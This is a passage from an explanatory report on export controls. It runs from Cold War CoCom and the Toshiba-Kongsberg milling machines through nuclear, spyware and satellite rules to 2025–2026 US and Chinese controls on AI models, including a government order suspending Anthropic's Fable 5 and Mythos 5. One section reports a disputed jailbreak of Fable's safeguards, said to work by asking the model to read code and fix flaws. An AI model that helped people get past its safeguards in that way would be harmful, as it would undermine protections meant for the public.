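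CoCom members rarely rejected a sale. They turned down 12 of 1,380 requests in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. From 1974 to 1977 it made more than 2,200 requests of its own, about two-fifths of the total, and the committee rejected none. American agencies had screened these requests before sending them to Paris, so the record doesn't prove favouritism, but it helps explain why French officials suspected the Americans of using the committee to hold back competitors.

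A government could also ignore a refusal by declaring a "national interest" exception, though members did so only about 12 times in CoCom's first 30 years. More often they kept awkward cases away from the committee. For example, when Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, it dealt directly with other governments at the highest level.

### How the Soviet Union got its milling machines

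A veto is also useless if the exporter lies about what it is selling. The Soviet Union learned from the American naval spy John Walker that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. Soviet buyers looked for machines that could cut quieter propellers. Early in 1980 they approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with a Moscow office, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics company Toshiba. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls.

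CoCom's rules barred sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools that could move in three or more independent directions, or axes. Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four nine-axis milling machines for about $17 million. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), each was two storeys high and could shape propellers 30 feet across. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model to a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg, which supplied the machines' control systems, told Norwegian officials that the systems were for simpler machinery. Toshiba Machine later sold four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, for another $10.7 million.

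Because the application described a two-axis machine, which was within the limit, the nine-axis sale never needed the other members' consent. Whether it stayed secret depended on the Japanese and Norwegian licensing offices, which were small. Wrubel reports that Norway had six officials overseeing export licences and Japan had 34 inspectors, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488 staff. None of the Japanese inspectors questioned the application, and Soviet engineers visited Japan four times to check on their machines.

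Accounts differ on how the secret came out. Japanese officials said that a Wako Koeki manager demanded money for his silence, did not get it, and wrote to CoCom in 1985. Pentagon officials said they had pieced the story together from clues. Neither account attributes the discovery to the ordinary work of licensing or customs officers.

CoCom could not punish anyone. Before the Toshiba case, the United States had mostly overlooked its allies' violations for fear that pressing them would break up the group. After an American newspaper reported Toshiba's Soviet contracts in April 1987, members of Congress called for a ban on the company's products, and one smashed a Toshiba radio in public. Toshiba sold billions of dollars' worth of goods a year in the United States, so a ban would have cost it far more than the Soviet contracts had earned.

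Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to Communist countries for a year, which King's College London estimates cost it over $100 million. The government also raised the maximum prison term for violations from three years to five and planned to more than double its inspectors. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company and filed charges against its manager. A year later, The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan curbs sale of illegal technology to Soviet bloc* reported much stricter enforcement in Japan. The threat to Toshiba's American sales probably did more to tighten enforcement than CoCom's own rules did.

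The military damage is much less clear. One Pentagon official estimated that the machines had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development, and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to catch up. King's College London reports estimates from $1 billion to $100 billion, a range too wide to be very useful. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Many of those machines went to military plants, and Soviet designers were making their own progress, so nobody can attribute the quieter submarines to Toshiba's machines alone.

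### Did CoCom hold back Soviet technology?

Soviet technology lagged well behind Western technology, but it might have done so without export controls. *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, a review of the evidence by the American diplomat Merton, finds little hard data on what the controls achieved. The CIA generally doubted that they worked, because the United States often failed to bring its allies along and the Soviet Union could usually find substitutes within its own bloc. In 1986 the agency estimated that Soviet chipmakers were eight to nine years behind American ones. It thought export controls were only "possibly" part of the reason and put more blame on poor Soviet management.

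Soviet organisations also made poor use of what they did buy. Xerox sold the Soviet Union 4,000 photocopiers, but a 1975 survey found many idle, while 85 per cent of design offices still copied drawings by hand on tracing paper. In 1985 the economist Morris Bornstein concluded that Western technology had raised Soviet productivity only modestly, because industry struggled to absorb it. This evidence weakens the case for the controls, since a factory loses little when it is denied a machine it would not have used properly. It equally weakens the more alarming estimates of how much leaks harmed the West.

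Cappiello argues in *Minding the Gap* that the controls had a larger effect. In her account, the Soviet Union changed its computer policy in response to them, and the policies of both sides widened the technology gap far more than anyone expected. Copying may have contributed, since the main Soviet series of mainframes imitated IBM's, and a country that copies its rival's existing models will usually stay behind.

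Merton thinks the best indirect evidence that the controls worked is how hard Soviet officials lobbied against them. But the lobbying shows only that officials wanted the goods, not that they could have used them well. Libya, for example, wanted a centrifuge plant that it may not have been able to run. A better test would compare the Soviet lag in goods on CoCom's lists with the lag in similar unrestricted goods. If the two lags were about the same, Soviet management would be a better explanation than the controls.

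### India's exemption

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has had an easier task than CoCom in some ways. Fewer companies can build a reactor or an enrichment plant than can make a computer, and most governments with such companies do not want more countries to have the bomb. Buyers could still look elsewhere for individual parts, as the Khan network did.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules allowed major nuclear sales to a country outside the five recognised nuclear powers only if it opened all its nuclear facilities to international inspectors. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and did not let inspectors into its weapons plants. The United States nevertheless agreed to trade civilian nuclear technology with India, and in 2008 it asked the group for an exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that objected, and any one of them could have blocked it. They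 dropped their objections in September, after India repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons.

Supporters of the exemption said that India had not passed its technology to other countries, and that the deal would place more of its reactors under inspection. Critics replied that it rewarded India for staying out of the treaty, and that imported fuel would leave India more of its own uranium for bombs. Both claims can be true, since the added inspections would cover only India's civilian programme.

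A small country that used its veto would have had to defy the United States over a rule that several large exporters no longer wanted to apply to India. French and Russian companies, for example, hoped to sell India reactors. The unanimity rule therefore gave little protection once the most powerful members had changed their minds. India now takes part in three of the four main control groups, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*, but it is still not a member of the group that was formed in response to its nuclear test.

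### How a rule against spyware caught defenders

In 2013 the Wassenaar members tried to limit sales of spyware to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software", roughly, as software that evades or defeats a computer's defences and then either extracts data or makes a program follow instructions from outside. The new controls covered products specially designed to create, deliver or operate such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

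The control on technology also affected people who find flaws in order to get them fixed. A researcher often has to show a software maker a working exploit and explain how it gets past the program's protections. That explanation could need a licence if the maker was abroad, or if the researcher shared it with a foreign colleague in the same office. The usual exclusion for published information could still cover someone who posted the flaw publicly, so the rule favoured publishing flaws straight away (full disclosure) over reporting them privately to the maker first (coordinated disclosure).

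When BIS proposed the American version of the control in 2015, security companies and researchers objected that they could not wait for a licence during an attack. BIS did not put that version into force, and American negotiators asked the other members for changes. In 2017 the members agreed that the control on technology would no longer cover exchanges made to report a flaw or respond to an attack.

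The drafters had described exploits by what they do, so the description covered those written by defenders as well as those written by spyware companies. The later exemptions depend on why people are exchanging the information, which fits the original aim better but is harder for officials to check. Correcting the mistake took four years because every member had to agree to the new wording.

### Russia's veto

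Unanimity becomes harder to reach as a group grows. If each member independently has a 98 per cent chance of accepting a proposed control, all members of a group of 17 will accept it about 71 per cent of the time, and all members of a group of 42 about 43 per cent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments influence one another. A single member that always refuses makes unanimity impossible.

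Russia has often used its veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member, and that creating one would require Russia's vote. Even without a veto, adding a technology can take up to three years, and the members hold only one plenary meeting a year. By contrast, Russia does not belong to the Australia Group, which coordinates controls related to chemical and biological weapons and strongly condemned the invasion, according to SIPRI.

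The Wassenaar Arrangement still works in part. Its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members updated the lists that year, and SIPRI describes the control groups' updates as incremental. The disputes concern newer technologies. In September 2025 the European Commission added quantum computers, advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the EU's own list as part of an effort to get around Russian vetoes, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025).

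Smaller groups of countries now adopt matching controls without waiting for the rest. During 2024 Britain, France, Japan, Canada and others each restricted some of these technologies under their own laws. To encourage this, BIS began in September to let companies export certain controlled items without an individual licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Eleven countries qualified for at least some of the 24 technologies covered. No member of such a group can veto another's controls, and companies still have to apply for licences to export these items to a country that refuses to take part.

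This arrangement is quicker, but it leaves gaps. More than half of EU member states have added their own controls to the common list. A trader can therefore move goods from a country that controls them to one that doesn't, and export them from there. CSIS counts fewer than 40 countries willing to enforce strict controls and nearly 150 with weak oversight. European governments are also wary of joining a new group that would openly target China, an important trading partner.

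The controls on Russia show that many goods can still get through when a large coalition restricts them. According to SIPRI, the EU, the United States and ten other countries agreed on trade restrictions against Russia and Belarus in 2022. In October 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the 549 weapons Russia had used in one overnight attack contained nearly 103,000 foreign-made components, or almost 190 each. Many such parts reach Russia through traders in places like China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. His figures show that the controls did not cut Russia off completely, but not how much extra it paid for the parts or how many more weapons it would have built if it could have ordered them directly.

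### The cost of controlling satellites

The coalition struggled because others sold the same goods. American satellite makers, by contrast, complained that their own government's controls were helping foreign competitors enter a market the United States had dominated.

For most of the period after 1976, the United States treated commercial satellites as arms. It began allowing launches on Chinese rockets in 1988, and in 1996 it moved the satellites to the Commerce Department's more flexible rules. By then, Chinese rockets had failed while carrying two American-built satellites, one from Hughes and one from Loral. Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, explains that an insurance broker wanted to know the causes before it would cover more launches. Engineers from both companies allegedly helped China identify the causes, and American officials feared that the advice would also improve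 Chinese missiles. Both companies later paid heavy fines.

Congress responded with a law that returned commercial satellites to the Munitions List in March 1999. The law did not address the violation very well, because the engineers had mainly given advice about rockets, and the companies' Commerce Department licences for the satellites had never covered such advice. The law also made it harder to sell satellites to friendly countries, not only to China.

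In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contained no parts subject to the American arms export rules and that China could launch them. The Space Review reports that Alcatel's share of the market rose from about 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004. A representative of the satellite parts maker Com Dev said in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that the company used to buy a lot of American material but now bought less because the delays in getting licences were "unacceptable".

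Critics of the controls also cited the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue, which Hoffner compares over a longer period.

| Launch years | US share of world revenue | Rules in force at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–1998 | 63% | Mostly Commerce Department |
| 2002–2005 | 41% | Munitions List |
| 2013 | 69% | Munitions List |

Given the third row, the drop in the second is weaker evidence against the controls than it first appears. The dates are also misleading, because the industry records revenue in the year of launch, usually at least three years after the order. Customers had therefore ordered the satellites in the first row while the old arms rules still applied, and some of those launched in 2002 must have been ordered before the 1999 change could have affected anyone.

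The market was shrinking as well. Via Satellite (2000) reported that world revenue from making satellites fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, and doubted that anyone could say how much of the American decline the controls had caused. The collapse of internet and telecommunications companies soon afterwards bankrupted some of the industry's customers. Merton reports a steeper fall in the American share of the commercial market than Hoffner does, from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent in 2005, followed by a recovery to about 50 per cent. Their figures clearly measure different things.

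Surveys offer more direct evidence of harm. In a government study published in 2007, space companies said licensing problems had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. That was about 17 per cent of the industry's foreign sales but only 1 per cent of its total revenue. A later study estimated losses of between $988 million and $2 billion from 2009 to 2012. These figures may be too high, because the companies wanted looser rules and could not always know why a customer had gone elsewhere. But they also leave out buyers who never asked American companies for a price.

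Hoffner concludes that the threat from ITAR-free satellites was overstated, and the products' history supports him. American investigators found that the best-selling model contained controlled American parts, because suppliers such as Aeroflex had not obtained the right licences. Its manufacturer, by then called Thales Alenia Space, had abandoned the whole line by 2013. Replacing every American part was evidently difficult. But a count of finished satellites would not include losses among American parts makers, such as those Com Dev stopped buying from, and Hoffner accepts that licensing was a real burden.

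In November 2014 most commercial satellites returned to the Commerce Department's rules. Congress agreed on condition that the ban on China remained, so a satellite with any American content still could not go there. The change removed much of the burden of dealing with allies while keeping the restriction on China that was the reason for the 1999 law.

China's space programme advanced quickly in those fifteen years. China launched the first test satellite for its own navigation system in 2000, put an astronaut into orbit in 2003 and landed a rover on the Moon in 2013. The controls may have slowed this progress, but we can't know how China would have done with American help. They probably limited its commercial launch business more, because few satellites were really free of American parts. The Chinese government could pay for its own rockets without foreign customers, so losing that business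 would not have stopped it from developing them.

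## What happened when governments applied export controls to AI models?

Satellites and machine tools have to cross a border before a foreign buyer can use them, but people abroad can use a hosted AI model without receiving the file that contains its weights. The United States tried two ways of applying export controls to AI models in 2025 and 2026, and China has proposed another.

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set country-by-country caps on exports of AI chips and added an entry to the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Exporters would need a licence if training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold is a rough proxy for a model's abilities, and officials can apply it without testing the model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future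 of Chinese AI* (2026) traces the figure to a 2023 executive order.

The rule did not cover open-weight models. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that nobody can practically contain weights after their developer has published them. The exclusion therefore made some sense, but like the exclusion for published material, it made sending weights to one foreign customer harder than publishing them for everyone.

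In May 2025 the Trump administration abandoned the rule, saying it had "stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review calls this a rescission, while the law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, calls it a policy of non-enforcement. Either way, the government was not enforcing the control on weights in June 2026, when it wanted to restrict two of Anthropic's models. Enforcing it would not have helped much, because the users officials wanted to cut off had never received any weights.

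### The letter of 12 June

Fable 5 was Anthropic's newest public model, and Mythos 5 was a more capable version for selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June.

It was an "is informed" letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. BIS uses such letters to tell a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. They take effect without a published rule or a public comment period. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. It covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, but not lawful permanent residents.

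Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice. An internet address may show that a user is in California, but not whether the user is a US citizen. The company therefore disabled both models for every customer. Reddie suggests that the shutdown may also have served a political purpose, and it did make the order's burden visible to Americans.

### The reasons, and Anthropic's reply

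Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter cited a rule about helping foreign military intelligence but did not explain how the models would do so.

Public information about the trigger for the order comes mostly from press reports. According to Reddie, a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned officials about it. Three days after the order, Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautioned that almost everything in the public record was second-hand, much of it from people with a stake in the outcome. At least one security researcher who had seen the Amazon work called it defensive research and disputed the word "jailbreak". Another report, based on a single source,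 said officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic said the government had never raised this.

Anthropic disputed the jailbreak, saying the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic said that outside testers, government agencies and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It conceded that someone would probably find one eventually. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to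 recall a model, no leading company could release a model.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in having this account believed, and outsiders can't compare it with the government's evidence. However, a group of security experts urged the government to reverse the order.

Hoefer sees two tests behind the dispute. Under an incremental-risk test, officials ask whether a model lets an adversary do much more than it could with other available models. Anthropic's defence assumes this test, which is close to the older idea of foreign availability. Under a capability test, officials restrict any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is on the market. The capability test is easier to administer, because officials don't need to know what every rival model can do, but it could cover nearly every leading model.

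Hoefer's best argument for the capability test is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. This argument is stronger for weights a developer is about to publish than for a hosted model. Anthropic could cut off access to Fable once the evidence was convincing, although it could not undo an attack already carried out or erase answers a rival had already collected.

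### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order with a second letter, which removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable. According to Fortune (2026), which quotes the letter seen by Bloomberg, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government on the models' risks had led to "significant progress".

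The same day, another AI developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners and had told the government who the partners were. It had received no letter compelling it to do so. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for companies and officials to coordinate releases, but after 12 June every developer also knew what the government might do to a company that released a model without its approval.

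Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter as saying that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model. Reuters first reported the decision, citing an unnamed source, and Anthropic confirmed it within hours. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Access to Fable began to return on 1 July.

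Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). "Alignment" could mean technical safeguards or something more political. Anthropic and the government were already in court over the company's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The quoted parts of the letters don't mention that dispute, but it is a good reason to make the evidence for such an order public.

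### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick's first letter cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The EAR allow BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using a provision that covers only certain countries to require a licence for every foreigner.

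To use either power, the Commerce Department also had to show that Anthropic was exporting something the department could control. Under the EAR, "technology" means information required to develop, produce or use another item. Weights probably qualify, and the Diffusion Rule treated them as controllable. In its letter, the department named the models themselves, which Mayer Brown believes it had never done before, and did not identify any item that the models were required for.

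Even if a model is controlled technology, it is exported only if the user receives it, and Fable's users received only answers. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. BIS had also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 on software that customers use over the internet. In Mayer Brown's reading, BIS consistently said in these opinions that such use is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. The cloud-computing industry has relied on the opinions for years, and they were still on the BIS website when Mayer Brown wrote.

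The department's best reply is probably that a model's answers can be used to copy its abilities, which is called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, did this by asking its models huge numbers of questions. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model, providing answers resembles transferring the technology. Harvard Law Review responds that a skilled programmer can also reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. The risk of distillation would also justify limiting bulk questioning better than it would justify banning a foreigner from asking a single question.

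Rozenshtein has also suggested that a particular answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This theory avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. It resembles the argument that an AI model's answers could be Restricted Data. But the letter restricted the whole model, including answers unrelated to controlled items, such as those about tax returns and poetry.

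The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights, because showing someone the weights probably is a release. Those employees were among the first people Lutnick exempted from the controls on Mythos.

Anthropic might also have relied on the exclusion for published software, according to Harvard Law Review. That seems a weak defence, because the public could use Fable only as a service, and nobody outside the company could copy or pass on the software.

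The pending Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would explicitly let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that existing law doesn't cover remote access. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, since legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency may already have.

BIS took a more cautious legal route with chips in November. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports a new rule requiring suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule targets remote use, but the licence applies to the sale of a physical chip, which is much easier to call an export than remote use is.

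A lawsuit nearly required a court to decide whether access to a model is an export. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in Washington. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the order had cut off Legion's software developers in Canada and that the company asked the judge to set it aside. Legion argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

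Legion voluntarily dropped the case after the government lifted the controls (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). Daniel Bernstein's challenge to the encryption rules also ended without a final ruling on whether they were constitutional, after officials loosened them. The government can therefore still use the same legal theory against another company. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical criteria, which would at least let developers know in advance which models concern the agency.

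### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI. China would ban exports of six of these and require a licence for the other 17.

The proposed bans include AI systems that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Tools that help people find software flaws would need a licence if they met certain benchmarks. So would the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three thresholds:

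| Threshold | Chinese models that meet it |
|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations in training | None released by 20 October, by ChinaTalk's account |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Four since mid-2024, including Kimi K3 and ERNIE 5.0 |
| Among the world's top ten | Depends on which ranking officials use |

The core technology includes the weights, source code and architecture, along with methods for training a model and running it faster.

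The computing threshold is the same as the American one, but the largest Chinese training runs have used only about a fifth of that amount. The size threshold covers more Chinese models because many use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small fraction of the parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) is active for any given task. This saves computing power, so a very large and capable model can stay well below 10²⁶ operations. But developers could evade the size threshold by stopping just short of 2 trillion parameters.

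The top-ten threshold is the hardest to apply. The draft does not name a ranking body, and a model could qualify on overall performance, specialised ability, safety, training efficiency or usage. A new model may have no public ranking until outsiders test it, so a developer that publishes the weights on launch day might not know whether it needs a licence.

Unlike the American letter, the Chinese ministry's rules distinguished between using a model online and installing it abroad. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and other online services without a licence, but installing such a model on servers abroad would need one.

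Weights that a developer has already published would be exempt. For new open releases, the ministry promises automatic licensing, which would let exports "proceed upon registration", according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thought it unclear what this would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*).

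The public could comment until 15 November, and Akin still described the catalogue as a proposal on 20 November. But one part has been binding since 16 October. Exporters must register before they transfer any of the 40 technologies abroad, license them to foreign users or sell control of them to a foreign owner. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster claimed DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

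### What Chinese developers held back

Some Chinese companies released less than usual after the draft appeared. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. Tencent cut cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

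The timing suggests that the draft influenced these decisions, but the companies had other reasons for caution. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would soon be able to do real harm. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Another developer, Z.AI, had reviewed the security of its GLM-5.3 model before publishing the weights in August, two months before the ministries proposed anything. Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive, since a company that publishes weights loses revenue from customers who would otherwise pay for its hosted version.

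ChinaTalk points out that the draft could also encourage companies to publish large models before the rules become final, because published weights would then be exempt.

Removing a model's cyber functions before release is weaker than withholding its weights but may still help. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive material out of training makes misuse harder at a reasonable cost, though no method eliminates the risk.

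### What each control can reach

| | US Diffusion Rule | US letter of 12 June | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a hosted model from abroad | Not covered | Licence required | Not covered |
| Sending closed weights abroad | Licence above 10²⁶ operations | Licence required | Licence above any threshold |
| Publishing new weights | Not covered | Did not arise | Automatic licence promised |
| Weights already public | Not covered | Did not arise | Exempt |
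| Status | Abandoned May 2025 | Lifted 30 June 2026 | Draft, with registration in force |

The June letter stopped foreigners from using Fable and Mythos within hours, faster than almost any earlier export control. It worked this quickly because Anthropic obeyed and held every copy of the models that it knew of. The order's speed is not evidence that it made anyone safer. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, an attacker who wanted the disputed ability could have switched models, while Fable's legitimate users lost access for more than two weeks.

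An identical letter about an open-weight model would have achieved much less. The developer could have taken down its own download page but not other people's copies, as happened with the Liberator's files. A government that wants to control open weights therefore has to act before they are first uploaded.

In the United States, the published exclusion keeps export controls from covering openly released model weights. The Commerce Department could write an exception for weights, as it did for encryption software and ready-to-print gun files, but opponents would probably challenge it as a prior restraint. An American exception would also leave Chinese developers, who are among the main suppliers of open-weight models, free to publish. China's draft would let its government examine such releases first. If the ministry approves them as automatically as it has promised, it will have a record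 of who published which model but will rarely block a release.

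## When did restrictions hold, and do model weights meet those conditions?

Control over every copy helped the June letter take effect, but other conditions also matter. The table covers seven conditions that help explain why some restrictions held and others failed. "Yes" means that a condition was present and favoured the restriction.

| Case | Few holders | Physical bottleneck | Tacit knowledge | Slow rediscovery | Control before publication | Weak civilian demand | Defence in time | What happened |
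|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Failed within months |
| Fission papers from 1940 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No | Held in America |
| Nuclear weapons since 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Spread slowly |
| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Failed within seven months |
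| Cryptography papers, 1980s | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Partly | No | No | Lapsed after about a decade |
| Encryption exports | No | No | No | No | No | No | No | Slowed companies, then collapsed |
| DeCSS | No | No | No | Unclear | No | No | No | Stayed online, but companies stopped selling such tools |
| Gun files | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Stayed online |
| H5N1 papers | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Partly | No | Partly | Published in full |
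| Software flaws awaiting a patch | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually held long enough |
| The NSA's secret flaws | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Held until a theft |
| Machine tools under CoCom | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Leaked, with disputed effects |

### Why each condition matters

Restrictions are easier to maintain in a small group, because anyone who holds a secret can leak it or refuse to cooperate. But even though only a handful of laboratories could study fission in 1939, Joliot-Curie's refusal was enough to end Szilard's plan.

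A physical bottleneck gives officials something to count or seize even after the information has spread. The Toshiba case is the weakest fit for this condition, because the milling machines reached Leningrad under false paperwork even though they were two storeys high.

Where a technology depends on tacit knowledge, someone who gets the documents still has to learn the skills. Lack of skill was also the main obstacle to misusing the H5N1 papers, but the plan to redact them failed because nobody could run a system for sharing the redacted details.

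Even if nobody leaks a secret, it lasts only until someone else discovers it. Others were fairly slow to rediscover the software flaws the NSA kept secret, but the agency lost a collection of them in a leak.

Controlling material before publication matters because officials can only give orders to holders they can identify. Encryption complicates this, because export rules kept restraining large companies for years after PGP appeared online.

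When civilian demand is weak, few people lose money from a restriction or lobby against it. But the order against Morland's article failed even though no business needed the article.

The condition that a defence arrives during the delay has more effect on how useful a restriction is than on whether it holds. Nuclear weapons fit this condition worst, because no one has developed a reliable defence against them. Even so, few people would call the delay in their spread worthless.

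Twelve hand-picked cases can't prove a rule. Even if each of the seven conditions were simply present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations, and twelve cases cover fewer than a tenth of them. Four of the cases concern nuclear weapons, so they are not independent, and anyone choosing the conditions already knows how the cases ended. Several of the ratings are also debatable. The cases can still show that some conditions aren't necessary for a restriction to succeed. Coordinated disclosure works without a physical bottleneck, and nuclear weapons have spread slowly even though there is no defence against them.

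### Skill that travels with the file

Restrictions held better when using the restricted information also took tacit knowledge. Pakistan reportedly had a complete bomb design from China and still needed several years to master it. Model weights have little of this protection, because the file contains what the model learned in training and a copy works as well as the original. The recipient needs suitable computers and people who can run the model, but doesn't have to train it again.

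Some know-how stays with the developer even if the weights are stolen, because the weights don't show which experiments failed. A thief could use a model without knowing how to build a better one. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggests that acquiring this know-how takes a lot of computing power. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can read other companies' published research.

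A model can also supply advice that once came from an experienced colleague. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models now outperform experts with doctorates at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. That doesn't show that a beginner with a model's help would succeed at laboratory work, which also takes manual skill.

Closed weights have few holders, and their developers can control them before publication, but a single theft could end both advantages. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The thief would have a working tool, just as the people who downloaded the NSA's tools did. Outsiders can't easily judge how well companies guard against theft, and a company whose weights are stolen may not notice or may choose not to disclose it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*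 (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists the security of weights and of unpublished training methods among its open research questions.

### Chips as a bottleneck

Few organisations can train the strongest models, because training takes thousands of specialised chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI concludes that computing power is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier.

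Many proposals for governing AI therefore treat chips much as nuclear controls treat fissile material. The comparison works well for training a model but poorly for distributing one. Every bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, so a government that limits the material limits the number of bombs. But once a model is trained, it can be copied any number of times, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of leading models within a year or less.

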